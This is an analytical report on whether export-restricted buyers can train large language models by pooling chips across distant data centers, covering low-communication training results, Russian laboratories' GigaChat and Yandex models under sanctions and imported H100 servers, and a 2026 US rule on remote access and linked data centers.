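With a fast enough link, even ordinary data parallelism loses little time. In *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks*, Nvidia describes training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half of them in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. The GPUs reached 49% of their peak speed, compared with 51% in a single data center. The software sent the gradients in chunks while the GPUs kept computing, which hid most of the delay from the 21-millisecond round trip.

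Nvidia does not give the speed of the link, but it must have been high. If the GPUs were H100s and each step covered 8 million tokens, a step took about 11 seconds. Each site would have had to send 680 gigabytes in that time, or about 500 gigabits per second.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Link speed, Gbit/s | Speed | Quality against one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14, three continents | 0.5 to 4 | Computing 83% of the time | Uncontrolled comparisons |
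| Nvidia, 2025 | 340 billion | 2, about 1,000 km apart | Not given | 96% of one site's | No result given, but no loss expected |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20, public internet | 0.5 down, 0.11 up (perhaps per chip) | Computing 94.5% of the time | Uncontrolled comparisons |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 8 learners, four US regions | 2 to 5 | About the same as one site's | Tested only on models of up to 9 billion |

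Cutting idle time can reduce quality when sites differ in speed. In a Google test with two generations of chips, learners were idle 16% of the time if the system waited for all eight before combining their updates. When it went ahead as soon as one update arrived, the idle time disappeared, but the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for the slower learners brought the score back to 37.0 without adding idle time. A buyer with both H100s and Blackwells would have to find a similar compromise.

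### Extra computation for the same quality

Measuring the loss of quality takes two runs that differ only in how the sites communicate. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, made many such comparisons. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both with ordinary data parallelism and with one to eight DiLoCo copies that synchronized every 30 steps. They then checked the pattern on models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. Their main measure was loss, the model's average error in predicting text that it had not seen in training. The table shows how DiLoCo changed it:

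| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

More copies increase the loss, but the effect is smaller in larger models. With two copies, DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

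An extra 1% of loss matters more than it may seem, because loss falls very slowly as developers add computation. For ordinary training, Charles and colleagues found that loss was proportional to *N*^−0.0953, where *N* is the number of parameters. They used 20 training tokens per parameter, so computation *C* grew with the square of *N*:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.0953 ÷ 2) ≈ *C*^−0.048

A developer needs about 1.01^(1 ÷ 0.048), or 1.23, times as much computation to cancel a 1% increase in loss. By this conversion, the penalty is equivalent to about 25% more computation for eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model and 6% more for four copies of a 10-billion-parameter model.

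A single cluster can also use DiLoCo with one copy of the model. This saves no communication, but it gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at every model size because the outer momentum step still helps. Four copies at 10 billion parameters need about 10% more computation than this stronger one-copy baseline.

A buyer with four clusters should not count on the penalty vanishing for models as large as DeepSeek's V3. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted predict that training with four copies will match ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters and reach a loss about 0.35% lower at 10 billion. The actual loss at 10 billion was 0.3% higher, and the reported penalty for four copies barely changed between 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The two largest models may have done worse than they could have, because the researchers predicted their settings instead of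 tuning them.

Google's later tests compared training with eight learners to ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. At 9 billion, the eight-learner model scored 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on image benchmarks, while the ordinary model scored 67.8 and 56.2. Differences of a few tenths are probably noise. Eight-learner models had lower image scores at all three sizes, but the gap closed in longer runs. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens scored 52.1 on images with eight learners and 50.6 with ordinary training. The longer runs are encouraging for a restricted buyer because leading models also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

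The team also tested models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as V3 does. One with 2.8 billion active parameters scored 67.9 on text, compared with 68.4 under ordinary training. A small conventional model did noticeably worse on images with 16 learners than with eight, though the team expects larger models and more data to narrow the gap.

Google published no quality scores for the 12-billion-parameter run across four regions. Douillard's announcement gives an average of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training, but these figures closely match the paper's results for a 5-billion-parameter model. The evidence about quality therefore comes from smaller models, though the four-region run is good evidence about speed.

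Compressing updates can also reduce model quality. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, rounding updates to four bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, but rounding them to two bits raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo also uses two bits, but its error feedback seems to prevent most of the damage.

For the two internet runs, the comparisons are much looser. Lidin and colleagues set their model against LLM360 K2 and Llama 2, which have a similar number of parameters and which their developers trained in single clusters:

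| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

Better training data could be masking a substantial loss of quality from distance, even though the comparison with Llama 2 shows none. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training data. INTELLECT-1 looks worse on the same tests. It scored 32.7 on MMLU, while the smaller Llama 2 7B, trained with about 40% more computation, scored 41.7. Different data could explain much of that gap too.

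### The burden of running many sites

The reports on the internet runs describe many problems. Early in the INTELLECT-1 run, fast connections would suddenly slow down for no apparent reason. Because the slowest link in a ring holds up the whole exchange, the team wrote a program that continuously measured the connections and rearranged the ring. Every few days a new group of chips joined, and the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the model. The team had tried letting the others keep training, but the new groups then caused small jumps in the loss.

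Covenant-72B had a different problem, since its organizers could not trust the participants. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the system used updates from only 16.9. It rejected some as poor or possibly copied, and it kept spare participants in case others left. Nearly a third of the submitted work went unused, a far bigger loss than the 5.5% of idle time. A laboratory that controlled all its sites could avoid most of this loss, though a group of companies pooling their chips might need some of the same checks.

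Fewer participants joined than the organizers had planned, so they extended the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model. Late in the run the loss stopped improving, and a smaller outer step helped. Engineers make such corrections in single-cluster runs too, but with DiLoCo they have more settings to tune.

Sites that respond late can hurt quality as well as speed. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) simulated unreliable workers that trained separate blocks of a very small model. When 86% of the updates arrived in time, the loss was almost the same as with all of them. At 61%, it was about 13% higher. The exact threshold may not carry over to DiLoCo, which is a different method, or to larger models.

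Decoupled learners reduce the training time lost to hardware failures, but Google's most impressive figures are for clusters much larger than any restricted buyer is likely to have. In a simulation with 150,000 chips, eight learners did useful work 98% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary training that could continue without the failed chips. With 1.2 million chips, the figures were 88% and 58%. The simulation assumes each chip fails about once a year, which is more than five times the rate of interruptions Meta reported for Llama 3. A buyer with perhaps 12,000 chips would gain much less, unless repaired or smuggled chips failed unusually often.

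The same design lets a site take part in training part-time. In one Google test, four learners trained throughout and another four joined intermittently, as they might at night when fewer customers need the chips. This cut training time by 25% without lowering the quality of a 2-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training saved no time, because it had to stop and reorganize whenever chips joined. A Chinese laboratory could in principle add its user-serving clusters to a training run during quiet hours.

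### A few large sites or thousands of small ones

Epoch AI has studied two kinds of pooling, one by a single company with a few huge data centers and its own fiber, and the other by a network of small owners on the public internet.

Epoch AI modeled a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites. Each step would process 1.1 billion tokens and take almost five seconds, and the sites would exchange gradients in less than a quarter of a second. Even if computing stopped during each exchange, a 100-day run would take only five days longer. Nvidia lost about 4% of its training speed over 1,000 kilometers, which makes this estimate more believable, though Nvidia linked only two sites and far fewer chips.

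Epoch AI still expects companies to build single large campuses as long as they can get enough electricity. Using several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and adds links that can fail. Data centers that share a training job can also be close together. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and an OpenAI paper quoted in *multicluster training*, a web page of notes on the subject, refers to "multiple datacenters in the same grid".

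Training runs across small sites on the internet are much further behind leading models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while leading runs grew about fivefold. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues reported in March 2026, did little to narrow the gap, since it also used about 1,000 times less computation than Grok 4.

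Epoch AI doubts that these projects will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to find enough chips. It considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle. It uses Folding@home, where volunteers lend their computers for medical research, as a guide to what volunteers might achieve. At its peak, that network had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

This conclusion is less comforting than it sounds for a restricted buyer, because the buyer in the pooling argument already has the chips. Grok 4 may also be the wrong target, since V3 took only about seven times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and Kimi K3 is estimated to have taken about 27 times as much.

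Using many sites remains a serious problem. Epoch AI calculates from the data of Charles and colleagues that going from one site to eight raises the computation needed by a factor of 1.5. This is higher than the 25% above, probably because Epoch compares eight copies with single-copy DiLoCo and does not rely only on the largest model. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one, and forty sites would need about twice as much. A buyer with 12,000 chips in forty small clusters would then get the work of fewer than 6,000 chips at one site.

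### Why reinforcement learning suffers less from distance

In pretraining, every site changes the model, so the sites have to combine their changes. In reinforcement learning, many machines can use the current model to generate attempts at a task, while one site scores the attempts and updates the model. The generating machines don't need to exchange anything with each other.

The attempts take up little data. If a step uses 4,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, they total 160 megabytes, which a line of one gigabit per second can carry in less than two seconds. Sending out the new model takes longer. A 32-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers is 64 gigabytes, which would take more than eight minutes to send on the same line.

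The generating machines can keep producing attempts during those minutes, because training still works when attempts come from a slightly outdated model. Epoch AI says the lag is often two to five steps. A generating site also needs much less memory than a training site because it does not have to store the optimizer's running averages.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a test of this arrangement, in which contributors around the world helped train a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines or groups of machines generated answers, with about four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the model. The team discarded groups of answers that gave no useful signal, such as those in which every answer was equally good. This wastes some of the work of generating answers, which is the easiest part of the training to spread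 across sites.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so it is not evidence that the same network could have pretrained one. The company specializes in distributed training, but it chose to train its later and larger model, INTELLECT-3, at a single site.

At the Beam run's reported ratios, generating attempts took around 55% of the chip-days in pretraining and reinforcement learning combined. Beam's developers did not spread this work across distant sites, but a restricted buyer with a similar plan could keep pretraining and updates in its best cluster and generate attempts on smaller clusters elsewhere.

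Generating attempts for reinforcement learning could also make use of weaker chips such as H20s, because the work is much like running a finished model for customers. Each site would still need enough memory to hold a complete model. A cluster of a few hundred chips may therefore be more useful for reinforcement learning than as one of forty sites in a pretraining run.

### How far the results reach

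No published test comes close to the run that would worry BIS most. The matched comparisons of quality end at 10 billion parameters, with four copies of the model. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, was trained over the internet, but it had no matched run for comparison and used only about 160 B200s at a time. Nvidia's model had 340 billion parameters, but that test used ordinary data parallelism over what was probably a very fast link. V3 and K3 are larger still, and a buyer might have thousands of chips at each site.

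For models of this size, researchers have relied on simulation. Charles and colleagues estimated the link speed that would keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a model like V3. Ordinary training would need 687 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo would need 72 with an exchange every 100 steps and 28 with one every 300. Four-bit updates and overlapping the exchanges with computation should lower these figures. Less frequent exchanges would slightly reduce the model's quality. The reported training of K3 across data centers might be a real example at this scale, but public accounts give no figures for speed or quality.

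As a rough estimate, four sites with 3,000 Blackwells each could do the work of about 10,300 to 10,800 chips in one cluster. This assumes that the chips compute 95% of the time and that the run needs 6 to 10% more computation, as it did for four copies at 10 billion parameters. A run that would take 90 days with all 12,000 chips in one cluster would take 100 to 105 days. If the run needed 50% more computation, the buyer would still have the equivalent of 7,600 chips, two and a half times what it has at any one site. These figures also assume that the lines between sites work and that the engineers choose good settings. A team doing this for the first time could easily lose more days to failed exchanges and restarts than to distance.

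## How Russian laboratories trained large models under sanctions

Russian companies face broader sanctions than Chinese ones and have far less money and hardware. Sber, Russia's largest bank, nevertheless released a language model with 708 billion parameters in November 2026. Its training run was probably about one and a half times the size of DeepSeek's V3 run, but small enough for a single cluster of about 1,600 H100s. Trade records suggest that Russian traders imported about five times that many H100s in five months of 2024.

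### What the laboratories had before the invasion

Russia's five fastest machines on the November 2021 Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard speed test, belonged to Sber and to Yandex, the country's main search company. Yandex's three, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, had about 3,800 Nvidia A100s in total. Sber had Christofari, built in 2019 with about 1,200 of the older V100 chips, and Christofari Neo, which added more than 700 A100s in 2021. Together, the five machines had roughly the same 16-bit speed as 1,600 H100s.

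The universities had much less computing power. Lomonosov-2, at Moscow State University, was about a ninth as fast as Yandex's Chervonenkis. T-Bank, an online bank then called Tinkoff, had no machine on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers.

This hardware was good enough to train the models of the time. Yandex used 800 A100s for 65 days to train YaLM 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model that it published in June 2022.

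### What the break with the West took away

A lawyer interviewed in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) said that most chip sales to Russia are now either prohibited or need a license that BIS often denies. Nvidia began shipping the H100 only after the February 2022 invasion, so Russian laboratories never had a chance to buy it directly, or to buy the H800 as Chinese laboratories did.

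Sber is also under US blocking sanctions (Faisal 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*), so American companies generally may not do business with it at all.

In July 2024, Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors and renamed itself Nebius. It kept a data center in Finland and now rents out AI chips. Kiselev (2026) notes in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that Nebius has since signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power, which no company based in Russia could have done. The Russian Yandex kept the search engine and the old clusters but lost the part of the group that could still buy Nvidia chips.

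Many specialists also emigrated. Kiselev mostly blames Russia's weakness in technology on insecure property rights and concentrated political power, and expects little to change while those remain. That may well be right about the industry as a whole, but Sber, a state-controlled bank, has still paid for several training runs.

### The models

| Model | Released | Parameters (used per token) | Starting point |
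|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM 100B | June 2022 | 100 billion (all) | From scratch |
| GigaChat, first open models | Paper in June 2025 | 20 billion (3 billion) | From scratch |
| Alice AI LLM (Yandex) | October 2025 | Hundreds of billions | Open weights, source not named |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra, preview | November 2025 | 702 billion (36 billion) | From scratch |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | First half of 2026 | 702 billion (36 billion) | From scratch |
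| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion (28 billion) | Not stated, but a new design |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion (41 billion) | Not stated |

*GigaChat Family* (2025) describes Sber's models as the first collection designed and trained from scratch specifically for Russian. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, noted that the open models did much worse than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and found the closed models' scores suspiciously high. On one coding test, an open model scored 0.378 and a closed one scored 0.87. The closed model could have scored so much higher because it was much larger, and by 2025 many models scored around 0.9 on that test, so Clark's doubt was reasonable but far from conclusive.

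Sber became more ambitious with GigaChat 3. *GigaChat3*, the company's ai-sage collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, dates the preview to November 2025. The developers took the main design ideas from DeepSeek's V3 but, according to ai-sage, "trained from scratch on our own corpus". This is plausible partly because the model's dimensions differ from those of V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so Sber could not simply have loaded DeepSeek's weights and continued training.

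A model trained from scratch can still learn from other models' output. The model card *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* says the wider training collection included about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, such as questions and answers generated from source documents, but does not name the models that produced it.

Yandex has relied more on other companies' weights. It trains its smaller models itself. According to the Russian cloud provider immers.cloud, Yandex trained a Lite version of YandexGPT on 15 trillion tokens, then on 320 billion tokens of higher-quality data. But Yandex said that the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro, from early 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Yandex introduced a successor family in *Alice, what's new?* (October 2025). According to LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, the company started the family's main language model from open-source weights and then pretrained it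 further on its own data. The database does not identify the original model, but it was likely Chinese, because most of the strong open models of that size were Chinese at the time. T-Bank did the same on a smaller scale, building its 32-billion-parameter T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen 3.

Starting from another developer's weights is an easy way around a chip shortage. That developer has already done most of the computing, and no export control applies to a Chinese model that anyone can download.

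### How far behind they are

Sber mostly compares its models with Chinese ones, usually versions that are several months old. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra averaged 67.6 across twelve tests, compared with 64.8 for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3, which was then about a year old, and 64.0 for a Qwen 3 model. It was ahead on several Russian-language and mathematics tests but behind on general knowledge in English.

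Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026) reports that Sber presented its next model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, on July 6, 2026. The model card *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* gives it an average score of 60.1, just behind DeepSeek V3.2 at 61.0. On a test of command-line tasks, however, GigaChat scored 13 and DeepSeek 29. DeepSeek had released V3.2 in late 2025 and replaced it with V4 before GigaChat 3.5 Ultra appeared.

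GigaChat 4 improved a great deal on such tasks. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, compares it with more recent models:

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 71.3 | DeepSeek 4.1: 61.8; GLM-5.3: 71.7; Mistral 4 Large: 77.8 |
| HLE (hard academic questions) | 23.9 | DeepSeek 4.1: 43.4 |

Faisal adds a test of long software projects, on which GigaChat 4 scored 35 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 74. Sber left the strongest open models, such as Kimi K3, out of its comparison.

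In May 2026, Yandex said that Alice AI LLM Flash gave better answers to business tasks than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, in 56% of cases, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026). This comparison is useful to a Russian company choosing a cheap model, but it has little bearing on the most capable models.

The headline of *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească* (Stan, 2026) puts Russia nine months behind China and the United States. Sber's own tables roughly support that figure for China, at least on the tests where GigaChat does well. The gap to the best American models is probably larger.

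### Which chips trained GigaChat

Sber has published weights, intermediate checkpoints and a technical report, but the model cards for GigaChat 3.1 and 3.5 leave out the training hardware. They do include one strong clue, which is that Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra "in native FP8 across all training stages". FP8 is an 8-bit number format that the H100 and later Nvidia chips support directly but the A100 does not. An A100 can emulate FP8 in software, but without any gain in speed, and few engineers would call that native.

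Sber therefore almost certainly trained the model on chips it did not have before the invasion, most likely H100s or similar Western chips. Huawei's newest chips also support FP8, but Reuters reported that in May 2026, less than two months before the model's release, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, was still only "hoping" to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. Sber also lists two servers with eight H100s each as the standard setup for running GigaChat 4, but this is weaker evidence because developers often name the hardware their users are most likely to have.

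Because Sber publishes its checkpoints, outsiders could settle the question with the test that Unemployment Labs ran on DeepSeek's models.

The size of the run is easier to estimate. Antipov reports that Sber raised its target for pretraining from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. At six operations per active parameter per token, GigaChat 4 took:

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

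That is less than 40% of the estimate for Kimi K3 and about 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. Under the same assumptions as for the Chinese clusters, about 1,600 H100s could supply that compute in 90 days, and 8-bit training might need fewer.

The reported cost is in line with this. A few days before the release, Vedomosti reported that experts estimated the model cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop, or roughly $53 million to $79 million. At $270,000 per eight-chip server, a typical price in 2024, that would buy about 1,600 to 2,300 H100s. The match may be a coincidence, because the experts may have been counting salaries and data rather than hardware.

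### Servers from India

The best evidence on supply comes from trade records. In October 2024 Bloomberg found that Shreya, a drugmaker in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August of that year, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The records list specifications for 998 of the servers, all with H100s. At eight per server, that is nearly 8,000 chips, with about five times the combined computing power of the five machines that Sber and Yandex had in 2021.

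The shipments were worth $300 million, or about $270,000 per server. This is close to the price in American smuggling cases, so the servers are unlikely to be cheaper machines that were mislabeled. Two Russian trading companies imported them, and the records do not show who used them. Sber and Yandex are obvious candidates, but so are the military, other banks and ordinary cloud companies.

The exports were legal under Indian trade rules, Tom's Hardware reports, though American rules forbade them.

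The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the start of the full-scale war, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. The Dell servers alone were worth far more than that. Yle may have counted only goods declared as Nvidia products and left out Nvidia chips inside other companies' servers.

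The flow seems to have slowed since. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that, according to a company called Kodik, the number of GPU servers reaching Russia through "parallel import" has fallen sharply from the thousands. Parallel import, which Russia legalized in 2022, means bringing in goods without the manufacturer's permission. Kodik's figures may be rough, but a fall makes sense because the Indian route became much riskier after Bloomberg named the companies involved.

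American prosecutors have concentrated on China. Gerut describes several criminal cases over AI chips, all involving buyers there, and mentions Russia mainly because investigators keep finding cheap, ordinary American components in its missiles. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles such investigations, told Gerut that the top enforcement priority is "anything with a China nexus". An exporter who sends H100s to Moscow may therefore face less scrutiny than one who sends them to Shenzhen, even though the controls on Russia are stricter.

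### Chinese chips and rented ones

Sber runs on a mix of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese chips and Russian chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Russian chips cannot replace the others soon, because the country's most advanced chipmaking plans aim for a process by 2030 that will be about 25 years behind the leading edge.

China is a more realistic supplier. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and 1% of them would nearly match the number of H100s in the Indian shipments. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted the same chips, and ByteDance alone had committed $5.6 billion. The 950PR is designed mainly for running trained models, and Huawei did not expect to ship the training version until the last quarter of the year.

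Software is another obstacle. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, said that any alternative chip would struggle against CUDA, the Nvidia programming system that is standard among AI developers. *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* also quotes him as saying that Sber's AI would at first be "slower and not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek". In the same interview, he argued that model size had reached a "saturation point" and that the next step was compression. Sber's shortage of chips gave it a reason to make this argument, but within six months it had released its largest model yet.

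Renting compute abroad solved much of the problem for Chinese laboratories but is harder for Russian ones. Unlike Moonshot, Sber is on the Treasury's sanctions list, so a foreign provider that accepted it as a customer would risk being cut off from American banks and from Nvidia. Kazakhstan may be a partial exception. A Reuters report from November 2026, translated by Charter97, describes growing cooperation on AI between Kazakhstan and Russia, but this does not necessarily include renting clusters. The same report describes Russian supercomputers as running on outdated GPUs, which is compatible with the Indian shipments because even an H100 was two generations old by then.

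Electricity is scarce too. President Vladimir Putin named it among the things holding back Russian AI at the conference where Sber presented GigaChat 4.

### Whether Russian laboratories have pooled their chips

Sber's model cards do not mention training across several sites, but this is weak evidence against pooling. The cards also omit the number of chips and their location, which a sanctioned bank has good reason to keep quiet. Outsiders learned of Moonshot's reported pooling only because people who knew about it talked to a journalist, and Russian engineers would risk more by doing the same.

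It is more informative to ask whether pooling would have helped. The table shows how long GigaChat 4's run would take on different sets of chips at 40% utilization, with no distance penalty:

| Chips | Days |
|---|---|
| Yandex's largest machine of 2021 (about 1,600 A100s) | 287 |
| All three Yandex machines (about 3,800 A100s) | 121 |
| 1,600 H100s | 90 |
| All the H100s in the Indian shipments (about 8,000) | 18 |

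With only the old hardware, pooling would have cut the training run from more than nine months, which is barely practical, to a normal four months. A laboratory with a fifth of the imported H100s in one building would not have needed to pool for a model of this size. But if the traders sold the servers in small lots to dozens of customers, laboratories would still have had reason to pool. The published records don't show which happened.

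The war has given Russia another reason to spread out its chips. Ukrainian drones struck data centers operated by Sber and Yandex in October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Decoupled learners would let a training run continue after such a strike, but engineers can already protect their progress by storing copies of the model elsewhere. The lasting damage is the loss of chips that are very hard to replace. Spreading them across sites limits how many a single strike can destroy, whether or not the sites train together.

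The government's response to the attacks may leave less compute for training. Stan reports that a decree requires owners of private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity to help keep the country's IT infrastructure running.

Even perfect pooling would not make up for how few chips Russia has. If one laboratory controlled every H100 in the Indian shipments and all five older machines, and joined them without loss, it would have about 9,600 H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is roughly twice the estimate for Kimi K3 and a seventeenth of the estimate for Grok 4. A training run of that size would leave no chips to serve Sber's or Yandex's customers. Russia may have other chips that no public record shows, but unless there are a great many, its laboratories need additional chips far more than a way to connect them.

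## How US rules treat remote access and linked data centers

For years, BIS controlled who could buy an advanced chip but did little about who used it over a network. Since an interim final rule took effect on November 19, 2026, a seller has needed a license for chips bound for a data center that rents a lot of computing power to companies from China, Russia or another arms-embargoed country. BIS counts the capacity of linked data centers together, so the rule directly affects pooling.

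### What needs a license

In 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity is not in itself an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows this exemption without ending it. BIS narrowed it by regulating the chips, not the rental service.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country with "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places,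 so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through its Singapore subsidiary.

The rule applies to data centers "wherever located", and its main targets are in third countries such as Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes it as a restriction on data centers in embargoed countries.

Under US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A seller therefore gains little by not asking who its customers are. The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

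The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Thai data center buys chips to serve local banks and a year later rents them all to Moonshot. The new rental can count as an in-country transfer even though nobody has shipped anything, because US regulations define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. The data center's owner or operator would then need a license. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the license requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

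BIS will review applications case by case, so this is not a ban. It has also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos people see online, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, and ByteDance and Alibaba do both. A provider may find it much harder to check which one a customer is doing than to count the chips.

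### How much computing power 12 million TPP is

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 eight-chip servers. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of 36,000, so the threshold is about 333 B200s, or 42 servers.

All the large overseas rentals with a published chip count are well above it. If all the Blackwell chips were B200s, the comparison would be:

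| Customer and site | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 108 |
| Tencent, Osaka | 15,000 | 45 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 | 7 |

At 40% utilization, 758 H100s could complete a training run of about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. They would need about four months to repeat DeepSeek's V3 run and more than 16 months for a run the size of Kimi K3's. Without a license, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a useful model, but not enough to train one of the country's best models in a reasonable time.

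TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not limit total computation. A customer who rents 758 H100s for a year gets about twelve times as much computation as one who rents them for a month, but both rentals count the same toward the threshold.

It also matters whether BIS adds up the capacity of different customers. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, a provider could rent 300 B200s to each of twenty unrelated Chinese companies without a license. If it applies to all of them together, it could rent that many to only one of them. The word "aggregate" in the threshold favors a combined limit, though it could also mean adding up the chips. A combined limit would make it harder for several companies to rent small shares of one site and pool them, but it would also catch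 a provider whose Chinese customers were unrelated.

### When separate sites count as one

A data center can fall under the rule because of what happens at other sites it is linked to, and the link can be purely digital. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate "as a unified whole".

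*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial example of such a network in the United States. The company WhiteFibre sells two data centers 83 kilometers apart as one logical cluster, with shared storage and a private fiber connection. If a provider abroad offered a Chinese company the same arrangement, with 200 B200s in each building, each site would be under the threshold but the pair would be over it.

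Low-communication training is a harder case. The definition matters only for sites that are individually below 12 million TPP. Four sites with 3,000 B200s each would fall under the rule even if they weren't linked, since each has nine times the threshold. Forty sites with 300 B200s each would have 36 times the threshold in total, though each site would be below it.

Whether those forty sites are "linked" when they train one model with DiLoCo depends on how BIS and the courts read each part of the definition:

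- **Replicating data** fits well. Every site holds a copy of the whole model, and the purpose of each exchange is to bring the copies back together.
- **Sharing resources** is doubtful. Each site uses only its own chips, although all of them contribute to the same model.
- **Balancing workloads** depends on the method. In ordinary DiLoCo, each site works through its own share of the text. Decoupled DiLoCo gives learners different weights and carries on without those that fail, which is closer to what an engineer would call balancing.
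- **Operating as a unified whole** could go either way. The sites produce one model and follow one plan, but each trains alone for perhaps a hundred steps at a time.

Reinforcement learning may fit the definition better than DiLoCo does, because a central site can assign tasks to whichever machines are free and send them all the current model. This is much like balancing workloads and replicating data.

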